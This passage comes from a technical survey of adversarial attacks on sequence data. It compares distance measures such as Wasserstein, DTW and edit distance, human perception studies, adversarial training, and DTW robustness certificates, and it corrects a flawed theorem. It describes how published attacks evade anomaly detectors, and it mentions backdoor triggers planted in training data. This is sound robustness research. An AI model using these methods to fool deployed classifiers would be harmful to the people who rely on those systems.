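Moving mass can turn one series into another only if both have the same total. The usual remedy is normalisation, which divides each series by its sum. Series that differ only in scale, such as 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, then have a distance of zero. Wang and colleagues describe no such step for their attack. Without it, the formula still gives a result, but any surplus is counted by how far it is from the end of the series, like an unpaired event in the scheme of Xiao and colleagues. In a series of 96 steps, adding 1 to the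 first value gives a distance of 96, while adding 1 to the last gives a distance of 1.

Negative values are a further problem, because mass can't be negative. Heart recordings, which Wang and colleagues attacked, normally dip below zero. Dividing by the sum may not help, because benchmark series are often rescaled to a mean of zero, which makes their sum zero too. Wang and colleagues don't say how their attack treats negative values.

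The formula can still be used with negative values if the perturbation $v - u$ adds up to zero. It subtracts one running total from the other, so it depends only on the perturbation and not on the series itself. When the perturbation adds up to zero, the result is the transport cost of moving what the attack removed in some places to the places where it added something.

Written this way, the formula also shows which perturbations add little distance. Suppose an attack changes each of 96 values by 0.1. The distance is 4.8 if the changes alternate between up and down, but 230.4 if the first 48 go up and the last 48 go down, although the Euclidean distance is the same in both cases. The budget therefore allows larger rapid jitters than slow drifts. That may help an attack escape a human reader's notice, since Gu and colleagues also suppressed slow drifts for being easier to notice. But breathing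 makes real heart recordings drift slowly, and a simple smoothing filter would remove much of the jitter.

The attack, Wasserstein PGD, replaces the usual projection in PGD with an approximate one. The new projection uses gradient descent to reduce the Wasserstein distance until the series is within the budget, though the result may not be the nearest allowed series. It stops after a fixed number of steps, even if the series is still outside the budget. Wang and colleagues found that the search worked better if they first capped the change to each value and then reduced the Wasserstein distance.

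With the best settings, the attack changed the model's answer for 100 per cent of the series in the five-class set ECG5000, 62 per cent in ECG200 and 74 per cent in ECGFiveDays. The classes in ECGFiveDays are two dates on which the same man was recorded, so a success there is not a wrong diagnosis. The rates for ECG200 and ECGFiveDays probably understate the model's weakness. Success rose and then fell as the Wasserstein budget grew, so the attack must have missed examples that the larger budgets still allowed.

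Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually beat ordinary PGD at the same scale of perturbation. They matched the scales by capping each change PGD could make at the largest single change in any of the Wasserstein examples. That cap allows all of those examples, so a perfect search under it would succeed at least as often. The result shows that their search was better than the PGD they ran, but it isn't evidence that the Wasserstein distance is a better limit.

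The size of the budgets is unclear too. One illustration in the paper shows a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 and a largest single change of 0.2, although under the printed formula no single change can exceed the distance. The experiments may have used scaling that the paper does not mention, such as averaging over the steps. Wang and colleagues base their claim that the altered recordings look more natural on plots of a few examples, and they describe no test with doctors or other readers.

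Missing normalisation can also distort comparisons between datasets. *T-Backdoor* (2026) examines backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model's training data, and uses the same distance to compare the number of spikes per frame in clean and altered event-camera recordings. A fixed trigger gave a distance of 17.94 on handwritten digits and 247.50 on CIFAR10-DVS. If each recording had a total mass of 1, a distance of 247.50 would need at least 249 frames. The figures more likely come from raw counts, in which case a dataset with more spikes gets a larger distance for the same relative change.

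### Symbols without times

Symbols in a string have positions but no timestamps, so their movement can't be measured in time. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The table for computing it is filled in the same way as for the spike-time distance, except that pairing two symbols adds 0 to the distance if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

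Without timestamps, the running example changes from ABCA to ACBA when B moves past C. The Hamming distance is 2, because the second and third positions differ. The edit distance is also 2, because the change requires either substituting both symbols or deleting B and inserting it after C. The Damerau-Levenshtein variant counts a swap of neighbouring symbols as one operation, which gives a distance of 1. Victor and Purpura noted that if a spike train is written as a string of zeros and ones, moving a spike is a swap, which the standard algorithm for comparing genetic sequences doesn't include.

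The distances differ more when symbols shift. Removing the first symbol of ABCABC and adding an A at the end gives BCABCA. All six positions now differ, so the Hamming distance is 6, but the edit distance is 2. Hamming distance overstates this shift, just as pointwise distance overstates the delay of a pulse. Swaps are less suited to long moves, since moving a symbol past ten others takes ten swaps but only one deletion and one insertion.

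All these counts weight every symbol equally, although a single symbol can carry most of the meaning. Changing one letter turns "the payment is now approved" into "the payment is not approved". In a log of program actions, one swap turns "encrypt, send" into "send, encrypt", and the file leaves the computer unprotected. But "the bank refused the transfer" and "the transfer was refused by the bank" are many edits apart but mean the same. Giving certain symbols more weight helps only partly, because their effect depends on context. For example, adding "not" before "approved" reverses a sentence, but adding "not only" there may hardly change it.

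### What each distance lets through

The table assumes that all prices are positive and that DTW has no warping window.

| Distance | Free | Cheap | Costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Nothing | Small changes to values | Moving a tall peak by one step |
| DTW | Stretching a stretch of equal values, changing the rhythm of equal pulses | Small changes to values | Adding or removing a peak |
| Position by position, timed from the first event | Shifting all events equally | Small moves that keep the order | Passing an event with another mark |
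| Optimal matching with marks | Nothing | Short moves, even past other events | Long moves, changed marks |
| Matching with unpaired events charged to the window's end | Changing marks | Short moves, additions near the end | Additions near the start |
| Victor-Purpura, spike times | Nothing, if there are no marks | Moves much shorter than $1/q$ | Additions, deletions and long moves, up to 2 per event moved |
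| Victor-Purpura, spike intervals | Shifting all events equally, if the end gaps don't count | Delaying everything after one event | Changing many gaps |
| Wasserstein on a normalised series | Multiplying the whole series by a constant | Rapid jitter, short shifts | Slow drift, moving mass far |
| Hamming | Nothing | Substituting one symbol | Shifting the rest of the string by one place |
| Edit distance | Nothing | One insertion, deletion or substitution, whatever it means | Rewording, even with the same meaning |
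| Edit distance with swaps | Nothing | Also exchanging two neighbours | Rewording, even with the same meaning |

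## Does a small distance mean the sequence looks real and keeps its meaning?

Every distance in the last table is small for some changes, and those changes aren't always harmless. DTW, for instance, can fail to register a change in the spacing of heartbeats. Papers often call an alteration "imperceptible" because its distance from the original is small. The word covers three separate claims: people don't notice the change, a detector doesn't flag it, and the correct label is still the same.

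Looking real and keeping the original meaning are separate properties, and two of the altered bank logs from the start each have only one of them. The log without the password change looks ordinary, but its original label no longer applies. The one with a negative time gap keeps its label but fails the simplest check of realism.

| Claim | Usual test | What to compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
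| People don't notice | Readers see a shuffled mix and say which sequences are altered | How often they suspect originals |
| A detector doesn't flag it | An anomaly detector runs on the same mix | Its false alarms on originals |
| The label holds | People label altered sequences without seeing the originals | How often they label originals correctly |

### What readers made of altered texts

In the largest human test covered here, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) surveyed 378 adults about short film and business reviews. Nine attacks had altered some of the reviews by replacing words. Each participant read five altered and five original reviews in random order and judged whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

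Participants gave the right label to 71.9 per cent of the altered reviews and 88.8 per cent of the originals. They were suspicious of 60.3 per cent of the altered reviews and 21.4 per cent of the originals. Participants mislabelled 28.1 per cent of the altered reviews, but the attacks account for only about 17 points of that, because participants also mislabelled 11.2 per cent of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the full 28.1 per cent.

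The results for individual attacks show that the first and third claims are largely independent:

| Attack | Labelled correctly (%) | Suspected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |

Only FGA's reviews raised less suspicion than BAE's, but readers labelled BAE's reviews only slightly more accurately than chance. BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the gap, and these words can reverse the verdict because "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences. Kuleshov's attack produced awkward reviews, but readers still understood their verdict.

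Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that reviews with more altered words raised more suspicion and were less clear, but the number of altered words had no significant correlation with whether readers gave the right label. For these texts, then, a smaller budget makes an attack harder to notice but no more likely to preserve the label. Changing even one word can change the meaning. In an example from another study, an attack turns "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", and the model's answer changes from negative to positive, which is hard to call a mistake.

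Automatic grammar checks are a poor substitute for human readers. Participants suspected 73.0 per cent of the altered reviews in which they saw no grammatical error, but only 44.6 per cent of those in which they saw an error. They may have taken errors as a sign that a person wrote the review.

The suspicion rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday reading, because participants learned about computer-altered text from the questionnaire and half of what they read was altered. The reviews were also at most 50 words long.

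### Matching the threshold to the judges

The "hardly memorable" example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues tried to set similarity limits by human judgement. They started with TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model makes a mistake. TextFooler represents each word as a vector and accepts a swap if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is at least 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

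Ten paid judges rated each altered text from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved its meaning, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. The wording of the question matters because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

Morris and colleagues then asked judges about pairs of words and about texts produced at several similarity thresholds. On average, judges agreed that meaning was preserved when word similarity was at least 0.9 and passage similarity was at least 0.98. They ran TextFooler again with these limits and a grammar checker.

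| Data | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

The changes also became harder to spot. On the single sentences, judges correctly told altered text from original text 69.2 per cent of the time before the new limits and 58.8 per cent of the time with them. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

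The drop in success doesn't show that nearly all the lost examples had changed their meaning, because the limits block every swap that scores too low, including harmless ones, and the judges' agreement is an average. Most of the drop comes from the word limit. Without it, success on Yelp rises from 5.3 to 74.6 per cent, whereas removing the grammar checker raises it only to 5.8 per cent. The true success rate for meaning-preserving attacks is below the original 93.2 per cent but may well be above 5.3 per cent.

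The experiment also compared the search methods of two attacks under identical limits. TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher than GeneticAttack's, but its limits were looser. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0 against 91.1 per cent under the loose limits and 12.0 against 10.6 per cent under the strict ones, but it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model.

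Even a perfect test of whether a change preserves meaning would not always show whether it preserves the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies passages as modern or early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Both studies attacked models from the time of BERT, a 2018 language model, or earlier, so their measurements of attack strength are out of date. The readers' reactions may not apply to newer attacks either, because a current language model can rewrite a whole passage fluently and neither study tested that kind of attack.

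### Eighty-two judges and a moving skeleton

Human evaluations don't always test what a reader might assume. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) attacks models that watch one person's movements and predict how a second person will react. The input is a series of skeletons with 15 joints each. Slightly shifting the joints of someone offering a handshake made the model predict a punch.

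Koren and colleagues had 82 judges assess the model's output, but did not ask them whether the altered handshake looked odd. For each of five target reactions, the judges viewed six predicted sequences, made with budgets from 0.075 to 0.45, and picked the first that showed the intended reaction. For kicking, 71 of the 82 picked the sequence made with the second-smallest budget. For departing, the published table lists only 56 answers, 26 of them for the same budget. The study used the most common answers to decide how close a prediction must come to the target to count as a success.

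To keep the input natural, they relied on a term in the attack's objective:

$$L_{temporal} = \sum_t \big(\|x'_t - x'_{t-1}\|_2 + \|x'_t - x'_{t+1}\|_2\big)$$

Here $x'_t$ is the altered skeleton at time $t$. The term grows when joints jump between frames. But it penalizes all movement, including movement in the original, and is zero when the person stands still. A fast punch in the original increases the term as much as an equally fast jerk that the attack adds. Using the perturbation $x'_t - x_t$ in place of $x'_t$ would penalize only the attack's changes to the movement.

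With access to the model's parameters, the attack reached almost every target reaction at budgets of up to 0.45, about 6 per cent of the range of depth values. Koren and colleagues give no success rate without the smoothness term, so we don't know how much the term lowers it. Their evidence that the term helps is a pair of drawings in which the movement has fewer sudden jumps when the term is used.

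### Smooth changes to heart recordings

Heart recordings have better evidence on smoothness. PGD leaves square steps in them that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed the steps by averaging the perturbation over neighbouring samples:

$$x' = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K(s_i, \sigma_i), \qquad |\theta_t| \le \epsilon$$

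The attack searches for $\theta$, and $*$ stands for a moving weighted average. $K(s,\sigma)$ is a bell-shaped set of weights over $s$ samples, with width $\sigma$. Han and colleagues combined five such averages, covering 5 to 19 samples, and set $\epsilon$ to 10. The averaging almost cancels rapid changes but leaves slow ones unchanged. With the narrowest average alone, a perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 shrinks to about ±0.2, while a long run of +10 stays at 10.

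Smoothing $\theta$ during the search matters because an attack that smoothed a jagged perturbation only afterwards could lose most of its effect, as happened in the loan data when broken rules were repaired.

The smooth attack changed the model's answer for 74 per cent of the recordings the model had classified correctly. Han and colleagues gave no comparable rate for plain PGD alongside this figure, so it is again unclear how much smoothness lowers the success rate. To measure its benefit, they asked two specialists to each tell original from altered recordings in 100 pairs. The specialists were right 95 per cent of the time on average for PGD and 62 per cent for the smooth attack.

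At least one of the two specialists could apparently see some difference between the smooth examples and the originals, so the abstract goes too far in calling them indistinguishable. One specialist scored 59 per cent and the other 65. Someone guessing would get 59 or more out of 100 about 4 per cent of the time, but 65 or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

To check the label, the specialists looked at 250 pairs of recordings and judged whether both recordings in each pair belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs. But this was an easy question, because specialists are likely to say yes when they see two nearly identical traces side by side. Asking them to diagnose each altered trace on its own would have been a harder test. Han and colleagues do argue that the label should hold because doctors rely on coarse features, such as the interval between beats,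 that small perturbations barely change.

These results seem to conflict with SFAttack, which filters out slow drifts on the grounds that they are easier to notice than jitter. Han and colleagues' specialists easily spotted the sharp edges that PGD leaves. Neither result shows which kind of change is easier to see at equal size, and the answer may differ between doctors and other viewers. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) has since used the smooth attack as a test alongside PGD.

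Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, measure smoothness directly. With $\delta = x' - x$, their measure is the variance of the steps between neighbouring values:

$$d_{smooth}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

Jitter that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.04. A sine wave of the same height that takes 100 samples per cycle scores about 2,000 times less. A steady ramp scores zero because its steps are all equal, although Chen and colleagues write that a score of zero means a constant shift. An attack can therefore tilt the whole recording without raising the score.

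They first considered DTW, since earlier studies found that it ranks curves more like people do than Euclidean distance does. But one iteration took 12.28 seconds with soft-DTW, compared with 0.05 seconds with the smoothness measure. The attack reached the chosen wrong diagnosis 99.9 per cent of the time. Like DTW-AR, it has a penalty but no cap, so the success rate doesn't indicate how rough the altered curve may become.

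### Fixed statistics, filters and speed limits

Chen and colleagues also hold two summary statistics of the altered recording fixed:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x'_i = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i)^2 = 1$$

The classifier rescales its input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which removes any change in the overall level or scale. The constraint on mean and variance keeps the attack from making such ineffective changes. It does little to ensure that the original label is still correct, because rearranging the values of a series doesn't change its mean or variance. For example, the series −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, 1, −1, 1 have the same mean and variance but very different patterns.

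Chen and colleagues add a third constraint for an attacker who injects a signal while the device is recording. Recorders filter out drift below 0.05 cycles per second and mains hum at 50 or 60 cycles per second, so the attack uses $x' = x + h(\delta)$, where $h$ removes those frequencies from the perturbation. The attack also has to work at many different starting times, because the attacker doesn't know when the recording begins. In simulation it still succeeded 99.64 per cent of the time. They did not build the equipment to try it on a real device.

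Moving objects have limits that come from physics. If $p_t$ is a car's position, sampled every $\Delta$ seconds, an altered path must satisfy

$$\|p'_{t+1} - p'_t\| \le v_{max}\,\Delta, \qquad \|p'_{t+1} - 2p'_t + p'_{t-1}\| \le a_{max}\,\Delta^2$$

The first inequality limits speed and the second limits acceleration. With half-second samples and an acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared, the forward-back-forward pattern from the earlier car example can shift each position of a steadily moving car by at most 0.31 metres, rather than 1 metre. A shift that builds up to 1 metre over several seconds stays well within these limits. According to Koren and colleagues, earlier attacks on skeleton data similarly limited joint angles, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

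*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* found that requiring drivable paths can weaken an attack a lot. But the right forecast can still change under this limit, because a car that has drifted a metre towards the next lane may really be about to enter it.

### Hiding among real data

All these constraints compare the altered sequence with its own original or with physical limits. TSFool, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2022, addresses a different problem. The smallest change that fools a model crosses the nearest boundary between classes, which may leave the series among examples of the wrong class. A slightly larger change in another direction can leave it deep inside its own class, where it would not look unusual.

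Their measure, the camouflage coefficient, is the ratio introduced earlier. For an altered series $x'$ from class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$,

$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j}$$

where $m_i$ is the average series of class $i$ and $d_i$ the average distance of its members from $m_i$. Suppose $x'$ is 3 away from its own class average, where members are typically 4 away, and 5 away from the other average, where 5 is typical. The coefficient is 0.75 divided by 1, or 0.75.

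TSFool first looks for real series that the network misclassifies although they resemble their own class. To find them, it builds a simple stand-in for the network that groups inputs by their visible values, and picks the series that the stand-in classifies correctly and the network doesn't. It then takes the nearest series that the network classifies correctly, moves it towards the misclassified one until the prediction is about to change, and adds a little noise in the same direction to change it. The method needs some existing misclassifications to start from.

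Wang and colleagues compared it with nine other attacks on recurrent networks trained on ten datasets. These are the averages for four of the attacks, with the size of the change given as a percentage of the data's range. Boundary Attack needs only the model's predictions and searches along the boundary between classes.

| Attack | Success (%) | Size of change (%) | Camouflage coefficient | Seconds per series |
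|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 76.8 | 22.7 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| C&W | 69.9 | 5.2 | 0.94 | 3.20 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.0 | 3.0 | 0.88 | 9.04 |
| TSFool | 87.8 | 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

TSFool's lead on the coefficient depends on the published averages leaving out each attack's highest and lowest results. For TSFool, this removes a coefficient of 1.60, which counts as a failure to hide the attack by Wang and colleagues' own standard. Its coefficient on a second dataset, 1.13, is also above 1. Over all ten datasets, TSFool averages 0.875, slightly worse than Boundary Attack's 0.865.

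The success rates are not quite comparable either. On each of the six datasets with two classes, at least one rival attack's success rate equals the network's ordinary accuracy to the last digit, such as 74.00 per cent on ECG200. An attack that flipped every answer would produce this match, because it would also correct the network's mistakes. TSFool avoids this limit by starting from series that the network classifies correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave the rival attacks the same starting series, the best of them reached 84.3 per cent, 3.5 points behind TSFool. In that test, Boundary Attack had a much better coefficient, 0.62, but succeeded only 39 per cent of the time.

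Two studies with 65 volunteers tested whether the coefficient matches what people see. In the first, volunteers judged whether each of seven heart recordings altered by TSFool fitted better with its original class or with the class the model had chosen. The original class got 258 of 455 votes. Most volunteers chose it for five of the recordings and chose the model's class for the other two. Wang and colleagues took the recordings from ECG200, where TSFool's coefficient was 0.63, its lowest on any of the ten datasets.

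In the second study, volunteers compared recordings altered by TSFool and by PGD, and 87 per cent of the votes went to TSFool's as the better fit for the original class. But PGD's changes on this dataset were about twice as large, so the volunteers may simply have preferred the smaller change. C&W would have been a better comparison, because its changes on ECG200 were the same size as TSFool's, at 4.41 per cent, while its coefficient was 0.95.

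The detector tests have the same problem. Four standard anomaly detectors flagged 49 to 71 per cent of PGD's altered data, 8 to 32 per cent of TSFool's and 7 to 34 per cent of C&W's. The last two ranges are nearly the same despite the difference in coefficients, which suggests that the size of the change mattered more. The detectors were also weak, and at most 7 per cent of their alarms on the TSFool data were correct. A detector designed for a particular attack can do far better, as the T-SHIELD filter did on false Wikipedia edits.

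### Does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

An attack doesn't always need to go unnoticed. Morris and colleagues give an example, building on a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues that matched limits on attacks to the situations where they make sense. Someone who uploads an illegal copy of a book wants to get past an automatic filter. The readers know that the file has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can read it.

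Many attacks on sequences can succeed even if the changes are visible. No person reads a bank's logs before the model does, and a thief cares only that the payment goes through. A network relay can openly delay packets to protect its users. Limiting such attackers to invisible changes would understate what they can do.

Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that adversarial text must read naturally in fake news, hate speech and phishing, because it has to get past a filter and then work on a human reader. A phishing email in garbled English fails even if the filter lets it through. They accept that this requirement doesn't apply where no human is involved, and ask researchers to state which system they have in mind.

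Chen and colleagues imagine a cardiologist who alters heart recordings to deceive an insurer's automatic check. He could instead submit another patient's recording, which would look entirely real. But heart traces are almost as individual as fingerprints, so the insurer could catch the swap by comparing the recording with earlier ones from the same patient. A small perturbation gets past that comparison, so a small distance is useful to the attacker whether or not a person ever looks at the trace.

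Small changes are also worth testing when nobody needs to hide them. If every sequence within the budget has the same correct label, any change in the model's answer is a mistake, and the tester doesn't need to explain who would alter the sequence or why. The CERN budget comes close to meeting this condition, because it approximates disturbances that occur in normal operation and don't move the crystal. The argument depends on the assumption about the label, so it is strong for a sensor whose noise has been measured but weak for text, where Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing fewer words didn't make the label more likely to stay correct.

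## Does robustness to one kind of change protect against another?

A defender may prepare a model for noise on each value, but the attacker may delay the whole series instead. How much this preparation helps depends on how much the two perturbation sets overlap.

The usual preparation is adversarial training, which in its standard form solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

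where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $S$ for the perturbation set. The inner maximum looks for the most harmful change in $S$, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to make that change less harmful. In practice PGD or another attack only approximates the maximum, so the model learns from whatever changes that attack finds. A certificate is stronger. It proves that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $S$, including those that no attack has found. Neither method gives any assurance outside $S$.

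Some perturbation sets lie entirely inside others:

| Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|
| Delaying events by up to $\epsilon$ | Moving events either way by up to $\epsilon$ |
| Squared Euclidean distance up to $\delta$ | DTW up to $\delta$, with squared differences |
| Up to $k$ substituted symbols | Edit distance up to $k$ |
| Changes within a budget that obey the domain's rules | All changes within that budget |

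If one set of allowed changes contains another, a robustness guarantee for the larger set also covers the smaller one, but a guarantee for the smaller set may not cover the larger. For example, a guarantee for squared Euclidean distances up to 1 doesn't cover a one-step delay of a pulse of height 1, because the delay produces a squared distance of 2. A successful attack from the smaller set also counts against robustness on the larger one, but an attack from the larger set may lie outside the smaller one, in which case it isn't evidence about the smaller set.

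Adversarial training against a large set of changes may not protect against a smaller, realistic set inside it, because the training attack may never reach the realistic changes. On the loan data of Simonetto and colleagues, plain PGD produced no valid examples, so training on its output would include none of the changes a real applicant could make.

### Training on impossible examples

Defenders would like to train on unrealistic examples because they are quick to generate. AIMED, a realistic attack that edits malicious Windows programs and runs each one to check that it still works, takes 45 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as PGD, an unrealistic attack. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic attacks protects a model against realistic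 ones.

The experiments compared unrealistic and realistic attacks on three tasks. For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells influential words, and the realistic one was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related traffic features consistent. For malware, the unrealistic attacks were PGD and two versions of Simonetto and colleagues' evolutionary search, and the realistic one was AIMED. The table gives the percentage of realistic attack examples that each model classified correctly. For malware, it uses PGD as the unrealistic attack.

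| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

On text, training on misspellings gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement against TextFooler, a synonym attack, that training on TextFooler's own examples gave. Against PWWS, another synonym attack, it gave between a third and just over half of the improvement from TextFooler training. On botnet traffic, training on PGD examples worked as well as training on examples from the realistic attack. On malware, training on PGD examples improved robustness by 0.58 percentage points, or about six files in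 a thousand. Training on examples from the evolutionary search did no better, even when all the examples obeyed the known rules for the features, so obeying the rules is not enough to make an example useful for training.

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unrealistic examples help if they change the same features as realistic ones and move the input in the same direction and about as far. Cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.39 between AIMED and the unrealistic malware attacks, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 on botnet traffic and about 0.9 on text.

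The direction and distance of the changes separate malware from the other two tasks, but they don't explain why training worked so much better for botnets than for text. The two text attacks moved the input in similar directions and almost equally far, while on two of the three botnet datasets FENCE moved it about four times as far as PGD. The other evidence fits the explanation better, since both botnet attacks mainly changed the number of bytes sent from port 443, and TextFooler's examples were more widely spread than DeepWordBug's.

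Whether one set of changes contains the other also explains much of the pattern. In the botnet training, PGD and FENCE had the same distance limit, so every FENCE example lay in the set that PGD searched. AIMED's largest changes to malware were far bigger than PGD's, so they lay outside the set that PGD searched. Misspellings and synonyms are different sets of changes, and neither contains the other.

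The three tasks also differ in ways unrelated to realism. The malware model was a random forest, but the PGD examples used to retrain it came from a separate neural network. The botnet score of 100 per cent covers only botnet flows, so a detector that flagged nearly all traffic would get it too. The judges in Morris and colleagues' study doubted that TextFooler preserves meaning, so TextFooler is a questionable standard of realism.

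Generating up to four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help on text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, no amount of computing will change that, but a fourfold increase on two tasks is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

The results for sequences are just as mixed. PGD training made one of Chakraborty and colleagues' models more robust to PERMTPP but made another less robust. Training on one spike-retiming budget made Yu and colleagues' network more robust to attacks under a different budget. All these results are for particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do more damage, so some researchers prefer certificates.

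### From noise to a Euclidean radius

Most certificates for large models use randomised smoothing. The defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the answers. If two inputs are close, their altered copies are hard to tell apart, so the combined answers can't differ much. The proof doesn't depend on the model's internals, so the method works with almost any model.

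Liu and colleagues smooth the scores of anomaly detectors, which score each window of a time series and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the median of the scores. They use the median rather than the mean because anomaly scores have no upper limit, and a few extreme scores can distort a mean.

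If a fraction $q$ of noisy copies falls on the same side of the threshold as the median, the decision can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 84 per cent of copies in agreement, $r$ is about 0.5. Moving the input by $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations, and even in the worst case a smaller shift can't carry the median across the threshold.

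The true $q$ is unknown, so the method uses a cautious estimate that is too high at most one time in a thousand. The certificate is therefore very likely, but not certain, to hold.

### From a Euclidean radius to a DTW radius

To turn $r$ into a guarantee under DTW, Liu and colleagues use the Keogh lower bound. For every step $i$, it takes the largest and smallest values of the original within the warping window $w$:

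$$U_i = \max_{|j-i|\le w} x_j, \qquad L_i = \min_{|j-i|\le w} x_j$$

These two curves form an envelope around the series. DTW has to match each altered value with an original value inside the window, so a value outside the envelope costs at least its distance from the nearer edge. The root of the summed squares of these distances is the Keogh bound, and DTW can't be smaller. (Here DTW also includes a square root.)

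Suppose every series more than Euclidean distance $r$ from the original has a Keogh bound of at least $e$. Then any series with a DTW distance below $e$ is within $r$ of the original, where the decision can't change. The task is to find the largest such $e$.

The answer depends on how far each value can move without leaving the envelope. Liu and colleagues call this distance $\Delta_i$ and define

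$$R = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta_i^2}, \qquad M = \max_i \Delta_i$$

For the pulse 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with a window of 1, the three middle values can each change by up to 1 and the outer two can't change. The largest Euclidean distance from the pulse within the envelope, $R$, is therefore $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. If the radius of the Euclidean ball, $r$, is no larger than $R$, a series can leave the ball without leaving the envelope, and the certified DTW radius is zero.

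This makes the certificate hard to obtain for series that vary a lot. It is also stricter than DTW requires, because the Keogh bound matches each value separately. For the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the bound is zero because both 1s can match the single 1 in the original. If DTW matches both 1s to that single 1, it must also match the 0 between them to it, so the distance is 1.

### An error in the theorem

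For $r > R$, the theorem gives the certified DTW radius as

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

The following calculation doesn't come from the paper. For the two-step series 0, 1 with a window of 1, both values can move by 1 within the envelope, so $M$ is 1 and $R$ is 1.41. With $r = 2$, the formula gives 0.73. But changing both values by 1.41, to 1.41 and −0.41, reaches the edge of the Euclidean ball with each value only 0.41 outside the envelope. The Keogh bound there is 0.59, which is $r - R$.

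The full proof in the appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It assumes that in the worst series, every value is moved to the edge of its envelope and all the remaining change is on the step with the most room. Spreading the remaining change over the steps in proportion to $\Delta_i$ gives a smaller bound.

A longer series shows that the theorem fails for DTW itself and not just for the Keogh bound. With a window of 1, compare

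- the original: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0
- the altered series: 0, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0

The Euclidean distance between the original and altered series is 3. Matching each of the four changed values with the next step of the original leaves four differences of 0.5, so the DTW distance is at most 1. If $r$ is 2.99, the formula certifies every series up to a DTW distance of 1.22, including the altered one. But the altered series lies outside the Euclidean ball, where the decision may change. For instance, the decision does change if the anomaly score rises steadily along the line from the original to the altered series and crosses the threshold at distance 2.99.

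The repair is simple. No value can change by more than $\Delta_i$ plus the amount by which it leaves the envelope. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most $R$ plus the Keogh bound, so

$$e = r - R$$

is a valid radius. The two formulas agree only when a single step has room to move. With 50 steps that all have equal room, the printed radius can be up to seven times too large when $r$ is barely above $R$, and the error shrinks as $r$ grows. Both formulas are positive for the same inputs, so the share of inputs with some certificate doesn't change.

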